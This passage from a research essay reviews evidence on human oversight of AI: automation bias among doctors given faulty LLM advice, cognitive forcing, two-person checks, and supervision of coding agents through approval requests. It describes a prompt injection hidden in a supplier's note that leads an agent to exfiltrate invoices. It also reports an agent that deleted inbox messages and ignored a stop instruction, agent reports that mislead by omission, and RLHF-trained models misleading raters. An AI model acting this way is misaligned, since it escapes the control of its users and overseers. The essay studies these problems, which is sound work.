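(*p*ₕ − *p*ₐ) × *V* > *c*,

where *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ are the chances that she and the AI are right, *V* is what a right answer is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Suppose she would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%. If the effort costs her more than 5% of what a right answer is worth, she will accept the AI's answer, although she knows she is the better judge. A general warning may lower her opinion of the AI, but it doesn't make checking any easier. It also applies equally to good and bad advice, so if it does work, it may just lead her to override more of both.

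The proposed remedy is a bonus for independent decisions. An agency that tried this would have to avoid paying staff to reverse good advice.

Long professional experience might protect people better than a training course. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

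| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A study of skin diagnosis that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026 was more encouraging. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that primary care physicians remained as accurate when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The two studies used different tasks, and the radiologists had just seen the system get ten cases in a row right, so experience may protect people less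 once they trust a system.

### Trained doctors and a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested doctors who had received the kind of training that regulators might recommend. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources.

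Half of the doctors got the chatbot's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis. Doctors scored an average of 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with faulty ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones.

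These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. So the training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a chatbot. Such an exercise can't show what the lecture contributed either, unless it includes a comparison group that skipped the lecture. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, in its discussion of other recent work, that training might also help doctors benefit more from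 good advice, which would be useful but is a different skill from catching errors.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. The 14-point difference does show that the recommendations influenced doctors, since a doctor who ignored the chatbot would have scored the same with either version. But part of that difference could be because the other version raised scores, rather than because the faulty advice lowered them.

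Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor might make the same mistake after reading an error in a textbook or hearing one from a colleague. To find out whether it matters that the errors come from AI, researchers would have to attribute the same errors to a person.

In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing a verdict attributed to either a computer or a human. The verdict swayed them equally in both cases. In signal detection terms, it changed their threshold for calling two faces a match but not their ability to distinguish matches from non-matches.

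This supports the reply, but it doesn't help a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. It does affect what a course should teach. If people follow wrong advice from any source, practice in checking a claim against the patient's records may be more useful than a course on how language models work.

### A warning about the case at hand

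*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a more specific warning. The 72 doctors, all trained in AI, each evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

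The rating came from three language models. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each produced a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the three. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green if it was 100%.

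Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The first trial, which found a 14-point loss, used different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT, so we can't conclude that the cues recovered about half of that loss. The score averages all six cases, so the doctors may have caught more errors, made better use of the sound advice, or both. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we don't know which of them helped.

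The traffic light seems the more likely reason, because it was the only cue that varied from case to case. In the apartment-price experiments, a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also helped people correct the model. But a general warning did not stop the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment from following the biased AI. Overseers can use a warning about a particular case, but not a general one, to decide where to focus their effort.

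The traffic light may work less well in practice, because Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves. Even GPT-5.1, which rated recommendations from its own ChatGPT version, could spot an error that it had not made. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, other models with similar training may make the same one and turn the light green. The next trial should use errors that the chatbot has actually made and record how often the light is green for them.

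If the ratings are good, a hospital could also use them without relying on the doctor's attention, by hiding any recommendation with a red light or having the chatbot try again. The trial didn't compare the traffic light with either option.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a requirement to consider an alternative. The usual version for algorithms is to have people record their own answer before they see the algorithm's. A caseworker who sees a score of 18 first may interpret the whole call in light of it. If she has already judged the call to be harmless, she will notice that the score conflicts with her judgment.

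The early evidence came from an online experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

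| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those pictures. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the overall figures, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain. Forcing would still be worthwhile here if missed errors did more harm than false overrides.

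The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second wait or a button seemed to work about as well as giving a first answer, so it is hard to attribute the benefit to the first answer itself. People also tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they liked and trusted most, so an agency that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

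Buçinca and colleagues also reported that, when participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When participants only had to find the ingredient, forcing helped both groups about equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In another experiment it cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw only part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but fewer still when they saw the complete solution.

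Giving a first answer also doesn't stop people from moving towards the advice afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimate, then another with the AI's advice. On average they moved 51% of the way towards the AI, whether this made their estimate better or worse, and the shift seemed larger under time pressure. An overseer who moves halfway towards every suggestion gives up half of her own good judgments while correcting half of each error.

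People who are unsure of their first answer are more likely to abandon it when an AI disagrees. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had the most. The researchers did this analysis afterwards with only 27 participants, so the exact figures may not hold. The result still suggests that a first answer protects people only if they have good reason to believe it, and that anything that damages their confidence could undo the benefit.

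### Listening to hearts with a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested a first answer with a good system that gradually breaks down, a situation that oversight is supposed to handle. They recruited 48 people in Germany to listen to recorded heart sounds through headphones and classify each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in their first years of practice, and 11 were more experienced.

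The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They presented 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI was right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last. In the last block, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and said how confident they were, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Everyone could replay each recording as often as they liked.

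Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that people who answered before seeing the AI's answer would catch more errors than people who saw it first. Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who answered first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right.

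The last block gives an unusually direct measure of oversight. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode it was right. The scores therefore show the share of the AI's errors that people caught, and random guessing would have scored about 50%.

The evidence that answering first didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. For the last block alone, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. A small benefit is possible, but a large one looks unlikely under these conditions.

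Falling confidence may explain why answering first did not help. As the AI got worse, people who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. Someone who answers first is reminded that she may be bad at the task each time a supposedly excellent AI contradicts her. People who saw the AI's answer first had no recorded answer for it to contradict.

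Only six of the 48 participants, three from each group, said afterwards that they had noticed the system becoming less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed. Like the Allegheny workers, participants overrode some individual errors without recognising that the tool had a general fault. A hospital that tracks the system's results over many patients would be better placed to find such a fault.

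The experiment has several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, and nearly half reported no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. Everyone heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. The mismatch between sound and picture began in the same block in which the AI's accuracy fell to zero, so it is unclear which of them produced the results there. The recordings also came with almost no information about the patient, whereas a doctor who could examine the patient would have more evidence to rely on. A system that fails this completely is probably rare, but a subtler fault might be even harder to notice.

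A first answer may be useful even if it catches no extra errors. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it could help doctors avoid the loss of diagnostic skills that Bainbridge feared, though it would take more of their time.

### Who should go first, the doctor or the AI?

A different trial tested how doctors can benefit most from a good AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, gave 70 American doctors written cases. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed or disagreed, and criticise both. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, while others gave theirs first.

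Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of seeing the AI's opinion second to 7.6 points in favour of seeing it first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first.

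This result doesn't contradict the case for forming one's own opinion first. The trial had no planted errors, and the AI was better at these cases than the doctors were, so deferring to it usually helped. A sequence of steps that encourages deference will look good in such a trial and bad in one where the AI fails. According to Columbia DBMI, both laypeople and doctors in the skin-diagnosis study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

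Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor's opinion can influence the AI's. Doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

An AI that has read the doctor's answer may repeat her mistake, and she may then become more confident in it. Software could prevent this by hiding the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own. In the heart-sound experiment, the researchers set the AI's answers in advance, so this problem could not have caused the poor results.

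### Adding a second person

Article 14's two-person check on biometric matches is based on the theory that a second person will catch the false matches that a tired or careless colleague lets through.

The flight experiments tested whether adding a second person helps. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation had failed to report. Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional crews. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang and colleagues had groups and individuals use an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

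People working in crews or groups can talk to each other, so one person's mistake can easily spread to the others. Each person may also make less effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less when a partner was also responsible for checking it.

A short calculation shows why this matters for face matches. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a share *r* of false matches, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. Both will wrongly confirm a share

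*r*² + *ρ* × *r*(1 − *r*).

| Checkers | Each wrongly confirms | False matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One careful person | 10% | 10% |
| Two careful people, independent errors | 10% | 1% |
| Two careful people, correlation of 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two less careful people, independent errors | 30% | 9% |
| Two less careful people, correlation of 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% |

These error rates are invented, but they show that a second checker can add very little if sharing the job makes both people less careful. In the last row, two people let through almost twice as many false matches as one careful person would. Adding a second check also means that more genuine matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of genuine matches, and their errors are independent, the police will be unable to act on 19% of them.

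The best argument for a second person comes from medicine. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed the evidence and found that a second reader increased the number of cancers detected and reduced the number of women called back for further tests, provided that the readers resolved disagreements by discussion or asked a third person to decide. The benefit came from people reading the X-rays themselves rather than checking a machine's verdict. It also depended on re-examining the case when the readers disagreed, whereas under Article 14 a disagreement simply prevents the deployer from acting.

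The Act's word "separately" suggests that each person must check the match individually, which is better than a crew deciding together. But paragraph 5 doesn't say that the second checker must not know the first one's answer. The results of Howard and colleagues suggest that knowing it would make the second checker more willing to confirm a match. Even if the deployer hides it, both checkers know that the software has already reported a match, so they share at least one source of error. A police force could weaken this influence by mixing in pairs of similar faces that the software had not matched, so that a pair's appearance on the screen would no longer suggest a match.

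Responsibility is harder to separate, because if an arrest goes wrong, each checker can point out that the other agreed. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that a force should record each checker's answer under their own name before either sees the other's. The records would also show how often the second checker disagrees with the first. If she almost never does, the force could insert some false matches to test whether she is still checking.

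## Do the same assumptions hold for supervising AI agents?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending emails or buying tickets. The overseer, often the person who gave it the task, has to supervise the whole series instead of judging one score or diagnosis.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why supervising AI agents is harder. A user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can see the problem only by connecting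 the request with the copying several steps earlier.

Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions, each with a 1% chance of doing harm, independently of the others. Without oversight, 45% of such tasks would include at least one harmful action. An overseer who caught 60% of the harmful actions would reduce that to 21%. Some of the remaining harm may be permanent, such as a deleted database. And if the user couldn't have done the job herself, she may be unable to tell whether it went well.

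Oversight of agents assumes that people read approval requests, can follow the agent's account of its work, and step in before the agent does damage.

### Do people read approval requests?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with work rather than growing trust.

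A high approval rate, like a low override rate, can't show this by itself. If one command in 100 were dangerous, users who rejected 3% could have caught every dangerous one. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which is more telling, although people may reject a plan just because they have thought of a better one.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Because the study only covers reported problems, it can't be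 used to estimate how often approval fails.

Anthropic also ran a test with a seeded error, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to its classifier, a model used to decide whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%.

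| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't depend on a few careless people. A simple 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%. The testers would also have added little as a second check. They rejected only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

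This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but weaker evidence about how often they do so at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it wanted customers to use, and it did not report how often they rejected safe requests. If they did so 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject all requests, they were still more than four times as likely to reject a dangerous request as a safe one.

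The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but unless Anthropic chose at random when each dangerous command appeared, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The classifier's results depend on the test. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic said at the time that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action.

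In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice assumes people check more carefully when they know a lot is at stake, which Anthropic's experiment did not test.

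### Would fewer or clearer requests help?

If people approve too much because they get too many requests, they should do better with fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

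People who had to approve each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, so cutting the number of requests almost in half brought no visible improvement. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anybody, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. It does show that people approve many unrequested actions even when they are fresh.

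Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people who had to approve or reject each action, 88% approved the agent's call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions instead of 40%.

They also blocked about 6% of the necessary actions. By the break-even rule, requiring approval at these rates reduces total mistakes only if more than about one action in 11 goes too far. In the experiment, seven in 18 did. Approval requests could be worthwhile even with a more reliable agent, because a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong refusal. The user can usually ask again for something she refused, but she can't recover a file the agent has permanently deleted.

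Before the day began, a third group wrote their own rules for whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act when it came to spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the agent did ask about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so comparisons with the other two groups are less reliable than the comparison between those two. People in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

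Hossain and colleagues kept the number of requests the same and changed what each request showed. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table adds sensitivity, *d′*, calculated from the approval rates.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
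| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have made people better at recognising unsafe requests, not just more likely to refuse. In the invoice example, they could see from the summary that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices. This made checking easier, as the drawn routes did in the large mazes. But it is uncertain whether the summary worked better than the log, as the 95% interval runs from about 20 fewer unsafe approvals per 100 to four more. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis.

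A developer who spent 33 seconds on each of 50 requests would need almost half an hour, so developers using the better display could again be tempted to approve requests without reading them. People may also do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. The summary can only describe what the software behind it has detected, and in a separate test that software found 89% of violations.

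### Can people follow the agent's account of its work?

The evidence on what developers do at work comes mainly from interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Some checked thoroughly, and one said he read and approved every line of important code. But developers also took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. When a task involved something unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

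These are sensible ways to save time if plans and summaries match the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tested whether they do, comparing the agent's final message with the automatic log of its actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. The message mentioned only about one action in 11. Final messages resembled the plan more closely as the work departed from it, although they did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. A developer who compares the final message with the plan may therefore be falsely reassured when the agent has changed course.

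The one-in-11 figure is less bad than it sounds, because a useful summary should leave out most of the files an agent opened, and because the method matched each statement to at most one action. "I ran the tests" counted once even if the agent had run them ten times. But a language model did much of the matching, and it agreed with a human reader about whether the log supported a statement in only 55 of 99 cases. Its errors usually favored the agent, so a stricter reader might have found even fewer actions in the reports. The share of actions a report mentioned was no higher in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't count on getting a fuller report when something has gone wrong.

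Reading the full record has problems too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that could browse the web and that displayed its plan, each action and screenshots. Participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket. In that attempt, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items, but the basket contained two.

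The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. A company that measures only speed and satisfaction can see a display as a success because it makes people faster and more confident.

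### Do people step in in time?

Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They usually gave it small tasks and checked the result. Checking afterward works for code they can discard, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Even those who noticed a problem midway found it hard to correct. One said that an agent rarely got back on track after new instructions, so he had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

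Usage data suggest that people move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News, reporting on the same study, says the share passes 40% among people who have used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

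These are again company figures, and they don't show whether the interruptions came in time or stopped anything harmful. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned when to intervene, because they no longer have approval requests to reject, or because they give the agent harder tasks.

Interrupting an agent also helps only if it stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Written instructions don't technically limit what an agent can do, and a stop button has to work even when the agent misunderstands its instructions. Refusing one action may not stop the agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent continue another way and couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit.

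Since people seldom watch every step, software could pause the agent for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about one action in 310 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. That is roughly one every five sessions, few enough for a developer to read each request properly. The patterns covered only obvious commands, however, and a harmless-looking script can delete files too. Real mistakes would also be very rare among these requests, which makes them easier to miss.

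### Does supervising agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervision gets worse the longer people do it. Checking an agent takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task. These abilities fade when the agent does the work and people only approve requests, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. Tired overseers then approve more requests. If developers train agents on those approvals, the training will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary, and mistakes will become harder to spot.

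This is a position paper without new experiments, and some steps in its argument have better evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the claim about attention. But it happened within single sessions, and a break might reverse it, so it doesn't show that the testers had become less skilled.

The evidence for lost skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the study did not measure whether they could catch an agent's mistakes. They also rely on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers found it hard to understand code they had not written. Developers would have the same difficulty with a colleague's code. Passi also co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not independent support.

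To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for six months, then have both groups review the same code, with errors planted in it. If the agent users caught fewer errors, that would suggest they had lost skill. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-written code, calls for controlled and field research on reviewers' fatigue, automation bias and skills.

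Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These points explain why adapting could be difficult, but not why people would fail to adapt. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is weak evidence that some people do adapt.

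They argue that better tools alone will not solve the problem, because even good explanations require an alert reader. They therefore recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether overseers catch them. They admit that monitoring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors seem the best place to start, because they would also show whether overseers were getting worse.

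### Judging answers beyond one's own knowledge

The claim that training on approval makes mistakes harder to spot has better experimental support. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

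So an overseer's detection rate can fall even if she is as skilled and attentive as before. The time limit made the task harder, and people with an hour might have caught more. But overseers of agents are often in a hurry too, and a developer who uses their approvals to measure progress would record an improvement that hadn't happened.

To study how people could supervise work they couldn't do themselves, researchers use a setup called sandwiching, in which the model performs better in a subject than the people using it but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and researchers then compare their answers with the experts'. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) used exam questions and timed reading questions. Non-experts who could question an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than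 the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

This result is more encouraging than the average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The participants could question the model over several turns, and they knew it was unreliable. But exam questions have settled answers, and the method requires experts who know them. Nobody knows the answers for a task that no expert can do, so researchers have to assume that what worked on exam questions will work there too.

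In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a less informed judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that software checked against the story, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

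Later work suggests that this hidden text matters. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate helped the judges when only the debaters could see the text, but gave mixed results when judges and debaters had the same information. A developer reviewing an agent's code can usually see all of it but may still not understand it, so the mixed results may be more relevant to her.

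In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. People judged these claims more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to one, though the gain was smaller for people who started out sceptical of mainstream views.

The results of AI help are less promising for code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews to help them. The reviews changed where the developers looked and increased the number of minor problems they found, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them any time.

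Some developers already use a second AI more simply. One interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. But if both agents tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Debate instead assigns the second model to argue for a different answer, so the judge at least hears a case against the first.

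## Should the law demand proof that oversight works?

None of the 41 policies Green surveyed requires an agency to test how its staff work with an algorithm before adopting it. He proposes requiring governments to do this for high-stakes decisions. He calls this institutional oversight because the officials who choose an algorithm would have to justify using it, instead of relying on the staff who work with it to catch its faults.

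### Green's proposal, from justification to monitoring

An agency would first justify using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

A decision needs discretion if staff have to weigh conflicting aims in circumstances that nobody could list in advance, as judges do in sentencing. Checking whether an applicant earns less than a fixed limit needs hardly any discretion. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and if outsiders can inspect its code and training data, whether or not staff trust it. The evidence has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm.

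| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely by itself | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

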